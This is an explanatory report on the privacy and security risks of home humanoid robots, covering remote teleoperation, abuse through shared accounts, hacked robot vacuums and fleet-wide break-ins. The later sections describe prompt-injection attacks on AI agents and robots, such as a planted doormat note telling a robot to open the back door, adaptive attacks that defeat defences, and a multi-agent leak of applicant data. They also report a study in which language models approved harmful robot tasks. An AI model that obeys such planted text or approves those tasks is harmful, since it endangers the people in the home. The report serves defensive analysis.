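In *teleoperation*, a person elsewhere controls a robot and sees through its cameras. 1X calls its version Expert Mode. According to 1X's *NEO*, the robot works on its own by default, and an owner can schedule a "1X Expert" for any chore it doesn't know, such as laundry.

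The owner starts by choosing a time in the app. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes set windows during which operators may take control. Robots in Life's *1X NEO*, an unsigned guide compiled from other sources, lists the owner's explicit approval each time, which is stricter. With set windows alone, the parent in the example home might open one every Tuesday afternoon and forget about it, and an operator could connect months later while the cleaner was in the kitchen.

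The operator then puts on a virtual-reality headset, sees through NEO's cameras and moves its body. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* identifies the headset as a Quest 3, a consumer model. In a Wall Street Journal demonstration in October 2025, an operator controlled every task. DroneXL (2025) reports that NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold a sweater.

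It is unclear how much of the time operators will be watching a household. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that operators would do much of the work at first, but also that NEO would do most things by itself when it shipped. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (July 2026), Mielnik still expected operators to control the first robots. If 10,000 robots each needed one hour of help a week, and each operator worked 30 hours, 1X would need more than 330 operators.

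1X has promised to blur people in the operator's view. Ynetnews describes blurred faces, while The Jerusalem Post describes blurred figures, which would hide much more. If only the face is blurred, the operator can still see a naked body, and anyone who knows the address can still recognize the person. The software also has to find the person in every picture. NEO's cameras can take 90 pictures a second, so ten minutes in view would produce 54,000 pictures per camera. A blur that worked 99.9% of the time would miss 54 of them. If the blurring happens on 1X's servers, the unblurred pictures will already have left the house.

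Owners can also bar the robot from rooms. Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, says the robot will never enter these rooms. Ynetnews describes a narrower rule, which keeps it out of places like bedrooms and bathrooms only while someone is operating it remotely. Under that rule, NEO might still enter a bedroom by itself to collect laundry, and film while there. Even a strict ban wouldn't stop it from looking through an open door.

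The rings around NEO's ears may let people nearby tell when someone is controlling it remotely. According to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*, 1X says the rings light up during remote control. On its product page, 1X says only that they show the robot's "state and status", and gives battery and attention as examples. A visitor would have to see the light and know what it meant.

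After the session, 1X may use what the robot recorded to train its AI. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X as saying that it doesn't sell this data or use it to build profiles, and that owners can opt out. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" a model's training on someone's data. Owners who opt out may therefore have little control over what the model has already learned from their data.

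The published terms don't settle these questions. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visits, orders and job applications, but does not mention pictures or sound from inside a home. 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025) require the buyer to accept that policy and defer the terms of sale until purchase. 1X may put detailed rules for Expert Mode in those later terms, but people who paid a $200 deposit could not read them before paying.

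1X has promised these protections, but no one outside the company appears to have published a test of the blurring, the barred rooms or the warning light, although journalists have watched NEO do chores. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries, so owners have had no chance to test the protections either.

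### Intimate pictures from test Roombas

The best-known leak of pictures from a home robot involved no break-in. Eileen Guo reported it in MIT Technology Review in December 2022, in *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*.

In 2020 iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuums, was collecting pictures of homes to train its software to recognize furniture, cables and other obstacles. It placed special development vacuums with employees and paid volunteers, who signed agreements to send video to the company. Before the software could learn from a picture, a person had to mark and name the objects in it, a job known as *data labelling*. iRobot sent pictures to Scale AI, a company that hired labellers around the world.

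Some of those workers, in Venezuela, posted pictures in private online groups where they discussed their work. Guo obtained 15 of the pictures. One showed a young woman on a toilet, and another showed the face of a boy, about eight or nine, who was lying on a hallway floor. iRobot confirmed that its vacuums had taken the pictures and said it was ending its relationship with the contractor responsible.

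iRobot stressed that these were not vacuums on sale to the public. It had modified them for development and put a green sticker on each one to warn that it was recording. The case is therefore poor evidence about what an ordinary Roomba sent to iRobot at the time. It says more about a humanoid whose maker plans to learn from its customers' homes.

Until the labellers posted the pictures, everyone involved was doing what they had agreed or been hired to do. The testers had agreed to send video, iRobot shared it to get it labelled, and the labellers had to look at it closely. Encryption between the vacuum and the server would not have prevented this, because the labellers needed to see the pictures. iRobot could have reduced the harm by deleting pictures of people before labelling, since a vacuum can learn to avoid a chair from pictures with no people in them.

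iRobot had also relied on its testers to keep sensitive things, including children, out of the vacuum's sight. That is a lot to ask of a family over weeks of recording. In January 2023 Guo reported that nearly a dozen people who had taken part in iRobot's data collection had come forward, and that testers felt misled. Even people who sign a form may not picture a stranger in another country looking at their bathroom.

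### When one partner holds the account

For many victims of domestic abuse, the abuser is the person who set up the devices. The World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that an intimate partner had physically or sexually assaulted 11% of women aged 15 or over in the previous year. Skilled hackers target very few homes in a year.

*"A Stalker's Paradise"* (2018), by Diana Freed and colleagues, examines how abusers use technology, drawing on 89 survivors and professionals who help them. Many of the attacks needed no technical skill. The typical attacker was a *UI-bound* (user interface-bound) *adversary*, the study's term for a person who is logged in properly and does harm through the same menus as everyone else. Security software has little to detect, because the password and the commands are genuine.

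For *Thermostats, Locks and Lights, Digital Tools of Domestic Abuse* (2018), Nellie Bowles of The New York Times interviewed more than 30 people, including victims, lawyers and shelter workers, about abuse through connected home devices. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it. Another woman's front door code changed every day. Often only one partner, usually the man, had installed the devices and knew how they worked. Some interviewees warned that switching a device off could provoke more violence, because the abuser would notice.

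The interviewees had sought help or worked with people who had, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common such abuse is in connected homes. But we can see from them how it works, and a humanoid would easily fit the pattern. 1X advertises that an owner can pilot NEO "from anywhere in the world" with the app and a virtual-reality device. If the parent's former partner had bought the robot and moved out, leaving the account in his name, he could walk it through the house without contacting a 1X operator.

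A camera on a shelf has a fixed view, so a resident can learn where it points and undress somewhere else, but a robot can follow her. It can also open a drawer, read a letter from a lawyer, carry off her phone or stand in a doorway. Børnich has said that NEO won't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. If that rule also applies to owners who pilot the robot, it would prevent some injuries, but it wouldn't stop an owner from using the robot to take someone's phone or car keys.

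The robot also gives the abuser an excuse for having a camera in a former partner's bedroom. A camera alone might raise questions, but a robot that puts away laundry has an ordinary reason to be there. No case of an abuser using a humanoid this way appears to be publicly known, which is unsurprising because so few homes have one.

### Whether the robot would refuse

A robot might protect people from its own users by refusing harmful requests. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested several popular language models that could decide whether to refuse. They asked the models how a robot should treat different people, and whether various tasks were acceptable and feasible for it. Some of the harmful tasks came from research on abuse through technology.

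Every model approved at least one task that could seriously harm someone, and the models overwhelmingly accepted a request to take away a person's wheelchair, crutches or cane. Several accepted requests to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife, secretly photograph someone in the shower or steal credit card details. The models also treated people differently by group. For example, one proposed that the robot show disgust towards Christians, Muslims and Jews.

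The models answered in writing, so the study measured what they would approve, not what a robot could do. They are also several generations old. Newer results conflict. The stronger models that Zhu and colleagues tested seldom behaved dangerously when asked for something harmful, while Sun and Zhang recorded no refusals in their small set of cases. The newest models are probably better at refusing obvious physical dangers, but a household can't rely on them to refuse.

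Even a robot that refused every openly harmful request would struggle to recognize domestic abuse, because abusive requests often sound harmless. "Put the crutches in the car" is a normal request before a trip to the doctor, but the speaker could also be trying to keep someone from leaving the house. "Tell me when she gets home" could come from a worried parent or a stalker. The robot would need to know whose crutches they are and what that person wants. Asking them would help, but they might not answer freely in front of the person who gave the order.

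### Why makers want people in the loop

Makers reply that remote help makes an early robot worth having. Børnich argues that a robot can't learn to work in real homes without data from them. He told The Wall Street Journal that anyone who bought NEO in 2026 would be accepting a "social contract", and that owners could choose how much privacy to trade for usefulness. An article in The Robot Report went further and argued for selling NEO as a body for remote workers, since homes are too messy and changeable for an early robot to manage alone. DroneXL praises 1X for being open about its operators and expects the need for them to be temporary. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* adds that the longer-term aim includes helping older and disabled people, some of whom might gladly accept an operator if it let them stay in their own homes.

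There is also a safety argument for using remote operators. An operator who sees a plastic bowl next to a lit burner will probably know what to do, while today's models often recognize a hazard but fail to deal with it. However, Road to VR points out that an operator wearing a headset works mostly by sight, with little sense of whether a surface is soft or fragile, and probably with some delay. The operator may therefore be better at noticing that a glass could fall than at catching it.

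Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) calls the plan a scam and doubts that NEO will ever be independent enough to be useful. The accusation goes too far, since 1X has been open about its operators. But the doubt about timing matters for privacy, because a household might accept strangers watching for six months but not for six years.

Makers can guard against abuse by staff with consent, background checks and access logs, which record who connected, when and for how long. Robots in Life lists background checks and confidentiality agreements for NEO's operators. Neither 1X's privacy policy nor its pre-order terms mentions a log of operator sessions. A log can be a strong protection if the owner can read it and someone at the company reviews it. Anyone who looked would have noticed the ADT technician's thousands of visits. But a log can't stop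 an operator from taking a quick photo of the screen with his own phone.

These measures protect the account holder from the company, but they do much less for other people in the house. In an abusive home, the log may even help the abuser by showing him when his partner was home and which rooms the robot visited.

### People who never agreed

1X's pre-order terms define "you" as the individual placing the order. That person accepts the policy and, once the robot arrives, approves the sessions and chooses which rooms are off limits. Everyone else in the house depends on those choices.

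McGee lists children among the people whose images a home robot may capture. A four-year-old can't consent to being filmed, so a parent decides for her. This works reasonably well while their interests match, but the robot may film her for years, and the footage may have been used to train several models by the time she is old enough to object. 1X states in its privacy policy that it does not knowingly collect personal information from children. That statement is about a website that isn't aimed at children, and it would be hard to apply to a robot in a family kitchen.

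A visitor can object to operators only if she knows they might be listening. A friend who comes over to talk about her divorce may assume the robot works without human operators. Robots in Life lists a feature that masks private conversations from operators. If the feature exists, the parent has to remember to switch it on, and the friend has no way to check whether it is on.

The cleaner's position is harder, because her pay depends on the parent's goodwill. For *Bystanders' Privacy* (2020), Julia Bernd, Ruba Abu-Salma and Alisa Frik interviewed nannies and parents about cameras in the home, and they treat the employer's power over the worker as part of the privacy problem. A nanny may agree to a camera because refusing could put her job at risk. A home robot also learns from the people it watches, so the cleaner might, without being asked, be helping to train a machine that will do her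 job.

McGee also warns that recordings a household believes are private may be sought by subpoena or search warrant. A subpoena can come from a private lawsuit, so footage of a carer losing her temper, or of a mother drinking wine at lunch, might end up in a custody case even if neither woman agreed to the recording.

Makers could give other people some control without giving them accounts. A cover over the cameras or a switch on the robot's body would let a cleaner stop the filming, and a spoken announcement at the start of each session would alert people who can't see the ear rings. More elaborate designs would give each household member separate permissions. A switch would help least in an abusive home, because the partner with the app would see that the picture had gone dark and know who had done it.

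## Does greater capability make a break-in more harmful?

Whoever controls a home robot, whether a stranger with a stolen password or a partner who owns the account, can make it do only what its body allows. In *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots*, Denning, Matuszek and colleagues (2009) tested those limits on three robots sold to consumers in 2008. The Rovio was a webcam on wheels, and the Spykee was a similar machine marketed to children as a spy toy. The RoboSapien V2 was a toy humanoid with gripping hands and an infrared remote control.

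The Rovio and the Spykee had poor security. The Rovio sent live video to anyone who could reach it over a network, even if its owner had set a password. Anyone who intercepted a Spykee's connection could collect its login details. But neither robot could do more than push light things along the floor. The RoboSapien could reach about half a metre up and lift a 250-gram object, so it could take keys from a coffee table. It couldn't open a door, light a match, or send out pictures from its camera. The researchers found no meaningful attack that used the RoboSapien alone.

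The researchers then used the two robots together. They had the RoboSapien pick up a set of keys and hold it where the Rovio could take a clear picture. A thief could use such a picture to copy the keys, though the researchers didn't do so themselves. The attack needed both robots, a remote control and a device to relay its signal, so a maker that tested either robot by itself would probably have missed it.

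A humanoid has cameras, hands and a network connection in one body, and it is much stronger than the RoboSapien. According to humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), each arm of Unitree's G1 can carry about 3 to 5 kg, which is 12 to 20 times the weight of the object the RoboSapien lifted.

Some of the harms Denning and colleagues worried about require very little strength from the robot. A small wheeled robot could trip an old woman who is unsteady on her feet, or play voices that confuse a man with dementia. A slightly stronger one could knock a bowl of grapes off a coffee table, within reach of a toddler who might choke on them. The harm from a break-in therefore depends on who lives in the house as well as on the robot.

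### One intruder, three machines

Suppose the parent in the example home also owns a robot vacuum with a camera. An intruder who fully controlled one of the three devices for an hour would have these powers:

| | Voice assistant | Robot vacuum | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Talk near the kitchen counter | Sound, floor-level video and a map of the ground floor | Sound, video from a standing height, and the contents of anything it opens |
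| Reach | The devices linked to it | Open floor | Counters, shelves, drawers and the stove |
| Move | Nothing | Itself and light things on the floor | Itself and loads heavier than the child |
| Unlock | The front door, through its link to the lock | Nothing | The front door, through the link or by hand, and the bolt on the back door |

The humanoid gives an intruder the most power in every row, but the voice assistant and the vacuum can't be ranked so simply. The assistant has no camera or wheels, but it can open the front door, which the vacuum can't. That is all a burglar on the porch needs, since he can do the rest himself. The humanoid makes the biggest difference to an attacker in another city, who could already listen through the assistant or watch through the vacuum but couldn't turn a knob or empty a drawer.

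Many protections in a house assume that no attacker is inside. The bolt on the back door opens from the inside without a key, because people must be able to get out quickly in a fire and anyone inside is assumed to belong there. Car keys hang on a hook by the door. A high shelf and a child-resistant cap keep pills away from a four-year-old but not from a machine the size of an adult. Distance also protects people. Denning and colleagues give the example of fireplace embers and flammable curtains, which are safe until something brings them together.

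The parent can't easily fix this by locking everything up. A robot that can't open the cupboard can't put the plates away.

### What a new skill adds

Sinha and colleagues write that, as these robots become more capable, "the attack surface scales with their skill repertoire." They make this claim about misuse and treat break-ins separately, but it should also apply to break-ins, because an intruder who takes over the parent's account can ask for anything the parent can. They also point out that an attack on a chatbot typically produces harmful content, while an attack on a robot can damage property or injure someone.

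A new skill can let an attacker do more damage for the same effort through a robot's existing entry points, but it doesn't add new ones.

Some skills add more potential harm than others. The ability to fold towels is almost useless to an attacker, but the ability to turn knobs is very useful. Skills can also combine, as the two toys' did. Ten skills make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of skills roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Nearly all of these pairs are harmless, but the maker has to find the harmful ones.

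The harm also depends on whether the robot's capability lies in its body or its AI model. An intruder who controls the robot directly, as a remote operator would, needs its strength, reach and cameras but not its intelligence. This is slow work, even for 1X's own operators. An intruder who instructs the robot in words relies on the model to carry out the task, so a better model makes his job easier unless it is also better at refusing such instructions.

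So greater capability increases the damage a break-in could do, but nobody seems to have tested how the harm changes as one robot gains skills.

### Attacks on real households

The best-known criminal attacks on home robots, in the United States in May 2024, targeted the Deebot X2, a vacuum from the Chinese company Ecovacs. Daniel Swenson, an owner in Minnesota, heard broken-up sounds from his vacuum and saw in its app that a stranger was using the live camera and the remote control. He reset the password and restarted the machine. It soon began moving again, and a voice from its speaker shouted racist obscenities in front of his son, according to Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs*.

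Swenson moved the vacuum to the garage. It had been kept near where his youngest children showered, and he thought about what the camera might have seen. On the same day, another hijacked X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while its speaker played abuse. Five days later, one in El Paso shouted slurs at its owners until they unplugged it. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that the total number of hijacked vacuums is unclear.

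Ecovacs blamed *credential stuffing*, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other services, according to OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). That may explain how the intruder got into Swenson's account, but not how he got to the camera, because viewing the video also required a four-digit code. Gizmodo reports that the company's server never verified the code. Researchers had told Ecovacs about the weakness in 2023, and the company was still promising a more substantial update in the autumn of 2024.

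The intruders used the speaker, the wheels and at least some of the video, which was most of what the vacuum offered. Swenson had the impression that he was dealing with "a kid, maybe a teenager", according to Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024). A teenager with the same access to a humanoid could have thrown plates, but might have chosen not to, since shouting through a speaker feels more like a prank than breaking things does.

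No injury from a hacked home robot appears to have been documented. The OECD's entry on the Swenson case classes the harm as verbal. The lack of injuries is only mildly reassuring, because nearly all the home robots that strangers could have hijacked so far were vacuums and toys, which can do little physical harm.

The record is probably incomplete too. Swenson knew about the break-in because the intruder made noise. Someone who wanted to watch his children would have kept quiet, and the family might never have found out.

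### Is a humanoid just another connected machine?

Security flaws reported in Unitree's G1 in September 2025 led to a disagreement over how much a robot's body matters. Jan Liphardt, who runs the robot-software company OpenMind, said that most connected machines have similar flaws. Mayoral-Vilches, who had examined the G1, replied that a robot both senses and acts.

Liphardt's point is well supported, since most of the known weaknesses in home robots could also have occurred in a doorbell. In ZHAW's *How secure are robots?*, Jorge Pena Queralta, a robotics expert at the Swiss university, similarly argues that the university's G1 robot is still secure despite the alarm about it.

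According to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*, Mayoral-Vilches's study concludes that humanoids are a unique concern because they can both spy on people and serve as a base for attacks. He calls such machines "technological Trojan horses". *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, supports his view. It argues that a failure now threatens safety and the physical surroundings as well as data, and cites a 2025 review that proposed treating humanoids as a separate security class with seven layers of risk.

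Liphardt and Mayoral-Vilches, who both have a commercial interest in the subject, are mostly talking about different parts of the risk. Liphardt is describing how easy it is to break in, and humanoids don't seem much easier to break into than other devices. Mayoral-Vilches is describing what an intruder can do afterwards.

Robot vacuums and modern cars also sense and act, so "unique" is too strong a word. The humanoid differs from them because it can operate almost anything in a house that a person can, including things whose designers never thought about hackers.

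### One robot at a time or the whole fleet

The number of robots an attacker can reach at once may matter more than what any one of them can do. The following illustration uses invented numbers for a fleet of 100,000 robots, each in a different home. It compares two kinds of break-in:

| | Separate break-ins | One flaw that reaches every robot |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance per year | 0.1% for each robot | 1% for the whole fleet |
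| Average number of homes affected per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| A typical year | About 80 to 120 homes | None |
| The worst case | Slightly more than a typical year | All 100,000 homes at once |

Under the assumed percentages, separate break-ins would affect an average of 100 homes a year (0.001 × 100,000), and fleet-wide attacks would affect an average of 1,000 (0.01 × 100,000). The tenfold gap follows from those assumptions. If the chance of a fleet-wide attack were below 0.1% a year, separate break-ins would affect more homes on average.

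The difference in timing doesn't depend on those percentages. Suppose one break-in out of 1,000 leads to a fire. Separate break-ins would then cause about one fire every ten years, which would add almost nothing to a fire brigade's workload. The shared flaw would cause about 100 fires on the same night. If many of those homes were in one city, it might not have enough fire engines.

A good safety record would also be very weak evidence that the maker's servers were secure. If the chance of a fleet-wide attack is 1% each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), which could give the maker false confidence.

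Some real flaws have reached only part of a fleet at a time. The Shark flaw was limited by cloud region, and UniPwn by Bluetooth range. Researchers reported both, and there is no public sign that criminals used them first. The chance that such a flaw exists could therefore be higher than 1% a year, while the chance that someone uses it to hurt people could be lower.

General-purpose AI makes the fleet problem worse because a model that understands ordinary instructions could take one sentence from an attacker and work out how to carry it out in each home. Without such a model, an attack on many homes is harder. Nobody can steer 100,000 robots by hand, and a fixed sequence of movements that turns on the stove in one kitchen will fail in a kitchen with a different layout.

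### What holds attackers back today

The strongest limit is that so few homes have a humanoid, which leaves an attacker with almost nobody to target.

Weak autonomy also limits the harm from a break-in, though less than it might seem. Lichtenberg quotes Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, who calls Elon Musk's vision of a future powered by humanoids "pure fantasy thinking" because the machines are too clumsy. Brooks expects that enormous spending on training won't make today's humanoids dexterous. If he is right, a hijacked robot will be bad at picking locks and finding passports. But causing harm often takes less skill than helping, since a robot must be fairly good to carry a pan of boiling water to the sink but needs no skill to drop it.

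Limited battery life offers the least protection. It would interrupt an attacker who used the robot to follow a resident all day, but not one who used it to light a burner, which takes seconds.

Criminals also have easier options. A burglar can break a window, and a blackmailer who wants intimate video needs only a camera, which a hacked vacuum already provides. It is hard to think of a common crime for profit that works much better with a robot's hands. People with a grudge against someone in the house, and people who want to frighten many people at once, have the most reason to want those hands. There are fewer of them than thieves, but a lack of profit won't deter them.

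Sales growth would remove the first of these limits, and better models would weaken the second. Makers are working hard on both, because a robot has to be useful before many people will buy it.

### Cheaper ways to find flaws

While robots gain skills, AI is reducing the work an attacker has to do. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports another tally of 97,664, more than double the 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. The share of flaws that attackers are known to have used stayed near 1.4%.

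A steady share of 1.4% still means that the number of attacked flaws doubles when the total number of flaws doubles. VulnCheck had listed 1,363 attacked flaws for 2026 by mid-November. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the company counted 495 in the first half of the year. If it counted both periods in the same way, the pace rose from about 83 a month in the first half to nearly 200 a month after that.

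Other counts show smaller increases. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%. Google found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by published flaws, because the published count has risen partly through a rule change that lets more organizations register flaws. The 1.4% is therefore a rough guide, and it leaves out any attack that nobody has noticed.

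Garrity thinks AI is more likely to help defenders. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, attackers had used only 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. When defenders find flaws first, they can fix them before anyone uses them. Cisco's security researchers, whose work Hinton describes, expect the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

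This argument is weaker for home robots, because it depends on someone making a fix and someone installing it, and many published robot flaws still have no confirmed fix. A fix can also help attackers. Google's researchers say that criminals are getting better at using AI to work out a flaw from its fix and attack machines that haven't been updated. According to Garrity, the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A family that updates its robot twice a year would often install a fix after attacks had begun.

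The kind of flaw may also be changing. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that flaws found with AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run their own code on a machine remotely. Such a flaw can let an attacker steal files from a laptop, and on a humanoid robot it could let them control the arms.

Home robots are not listed separately in any of these counts. A third of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 were in software for running websites, of which attackers can find millions. So few humanoids are in homes now that they are poor targets even for an attacker whose AI tools cost almost nothing. But finding a flaw takes about the same work whether the robot is in 200 homes or 200,000, so the search becomes more worthwhile with each robot sold.

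## Can permissions keep hostile instructions from becoming actions?

Attackers will probably keep finding ways to mislead the model, so some engineers no longer rely on it to refuse hostile instructions. They add a separate check that blocks any action the household hasn't permitted before it is carried out, even if the model has badly misread the situation.

### Why better training isn't enough

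Databases once mixed up commands and data, as language models still do. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers solved this by fixing the command's structure before adding the typed text, so the database treats that text only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this fix doesn't work for language models because ordinary language lacks the formal grammar that separates commands from data in a database. For example, "Leave the back door open" looks the same in a parent's request, a novel and a burglar's note.

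Better training helps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test of the company's newest models, in which planted instructions succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. When an added program checked each action, none of 720 attempts succeeded. However, the testers had developed the attacks against an older model.

Attackers succeed much more often when they can adapt to a defence. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve defences that trained the model or filtered its input. Most had been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but attackers who knew how they worked got past most of them over 90% of the time. Repeated attempts also raise the success rate, which for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was 4.7% with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. A burglar won't get a hundred attempts at one family's robot, but he could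 buy a robot of the same model and practise on it.

To compare the safeguards, suppose the parent in the example home is at work and the robot is alone. It finds a note that a burglar left on the doormat, with an instruction to open the back door for a courier. A week later, a real courier with a heavy parcel leaves a card with almost the same words. An ideal safeguard would keep the burglar out and let the courier in.

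Four designs might help. Nearly all the measurements of them come from software agents, AI programs that handle tasks such as email, shopping and bank transfers, so the results are only a rough guide to how a robot would perform.

### Recording where information came from

A system that uses *source tracking* labels each piece of information with its origin and lets only information from certain origins influence an action. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trusts three origins: the user's own request, an authenticated source that the user named, and protected records such as past orders. The system treats everything else as text an attacker might have written.

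For each task, a language model that sees only trusted information decides which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. A conventional program then checks every action that would change something or send data out, and requires each sensitive value to appear word for word in an approved source. Rewording a hostile email can't get a value past this check, because the check depends on where the value came from.

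ROPE kept attack success at 0.3% or less on AgentDyn, a demanding set of tasks, and agents completed up to 84% as many tasks as they did without it. In another test, a program rewrote each attack over six rounds to beat the defence. This barely changed the attack success rate against ROPE, but with one model it raised the rate against a rival defence, DRIFT, from 7.1% to 28.5%.

Source tracking would keep the burglar from getting in through the back door, because a piece of paper on the doormat can't authorize opening it. It would keep the courier out for the same reason. Ma and colleagues found a similar case in which a user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill by following the instructions on the bill. ROPE, which could not have told a real account number from a false one, blocked the payment because the number appeared only on the bill.

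The parent could avoid this by arranging the delivery with the robot that morning, or by naming the delivery company and letting the robot accept authenticated messages from it. Liu and colleagues want each piece of information to carry a record of who supplied it, how fresh it is and which actions it may influence. A camera can't verify who wrote a card the way an email service can verify a sender. A cautious robot would therefore let a recipe affect how it makes the soup the parent asked for, but wouldn't start a new task because of any printed text.

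ROPE checks the agent's actions but not its messages to the user. In 23 of the 51 attacks that still succeeded, the harm was in such a message. The burglar's note could lead the robot to tell the parent that a courier is waiting, and she might then open the door herself.

### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. The planner writes a short program based on the user's request, without seeing any untrusted content. The reader extracts values such as names and dates from emails or web pages but can't take any action. A hostile email can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program. A third component runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), this component labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy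 before each action.

Narisetty and colleagues cite completion rates on AgentDojo, an older set of tasks, of 77% with CaMeL and 84% without any defence. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks that required them to change plans along the way and follow some helpful instructions from third parties, such as a prompt to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of four models. It also let no attack through, but an agent that took no actions would get the same result.

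If the parent had asked the robot to tidy the hall, its program would contain no step for opening a door, so neither the burglar nor the courier would get in. If she had instead said, "Let the courier in when he comes," the program would include a door-opening step that depends on what the reader reports, and the burglar's note might trigger it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) confirms that untrusted content can still affect which planned branch a program follows.

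They also found that CaMeL can fail when agents pass text to one another. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. The first agent read the database and the second passed the text on. The third treated the instruction as a request from its own user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. The example home has the same weakness if the voice assistant reads the family calendar and passes requests to the humanoid.

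One repair sends trusted instructions through one channel and data through another. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels. The standard attacks in that test seldom exploited the gap left by separate protection, but an attacker who knew about it could. The repair also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly with the strongest models.

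Separating planning from untrusted input is harder in a robot than in an email agent, because a robot has to look at the room to plan, and the same image may contain both the cup it needs and a note with hostile instructions. A vision-language-action model may have no separate planner to protect. The design therefore best suits robots in which one model plans in words and other software carries out the steps.

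### Permission for one door at one time

Another approach is to give the robot only the permissions that its current task needs. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns each authenticated request into a permission with limits on its purpose, the things it covers, spending and duration. Text the model produces can't create or widen a permission.

A household could use limits like these:

| Who asks | What the robot may do | Where and when |
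|---|---|---|
| Parent | Open the back door once for the delivery company | Tuesday, 2 to 3 p.m. |
| Cleaner | Wash dishes and carry laundry, but not use the stove | Kitchen and hall, Tuesday mornings |
| Child | Fetch toys and books, but nothing from the medicine shelf | Ground floor, when an adult is home |

People seem to want rules this detailed. In 2018, Weijia He and colleagues surveyed 425 people about who should be allowed to use various features of connected home devices. Their answers differed greatly between features of the same device, and also depended on who wanted to use the feature.

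PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences, tied for lowest in 14, and reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. In a small test, none of 30 attacks adapted to PACE succeeded. However, the version tested can sometimes restore an action that one of its checks blocked. Some of the guarantees the researchers proved apply only to a stricter version, which they didn't test.

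Tests by other teams found a much higher cost for Progent, an earlier system that sets rules for each action. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without the defence and the second is with it:

| Defence | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE | AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 36.7% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, with GPT-4o | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |
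| Progent | AgentDyn, with GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 25.0% |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 2.6% | 45.2% → 25.8% |

The first row comes from Ma and colleagues, the next three from Li, Wen and colleagues, and the last from Narisetty and colleagues. Only the last row uses an attack adapted to the defence, and it counts tasks completed during attacks. That attack was a single handwritten template tested against a small model, so the low success rate may partly reflect a weak attack. All these models are now old, and newer ones might lose less usefulness because they plan better.

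With narrow permissions, the robot can let in a courier during the arranged hour but not a burglar or an unexpected courier at other times. A burglar who comes during that hour might still get in, though a one-time code from the delivery company would help. A similar gap exists if the robot takes the rubbish out through the back door every evening, because it must then have permission to open that door. Narisetty and colleagues regard attacks that use only permitted actions as the next thing to test.

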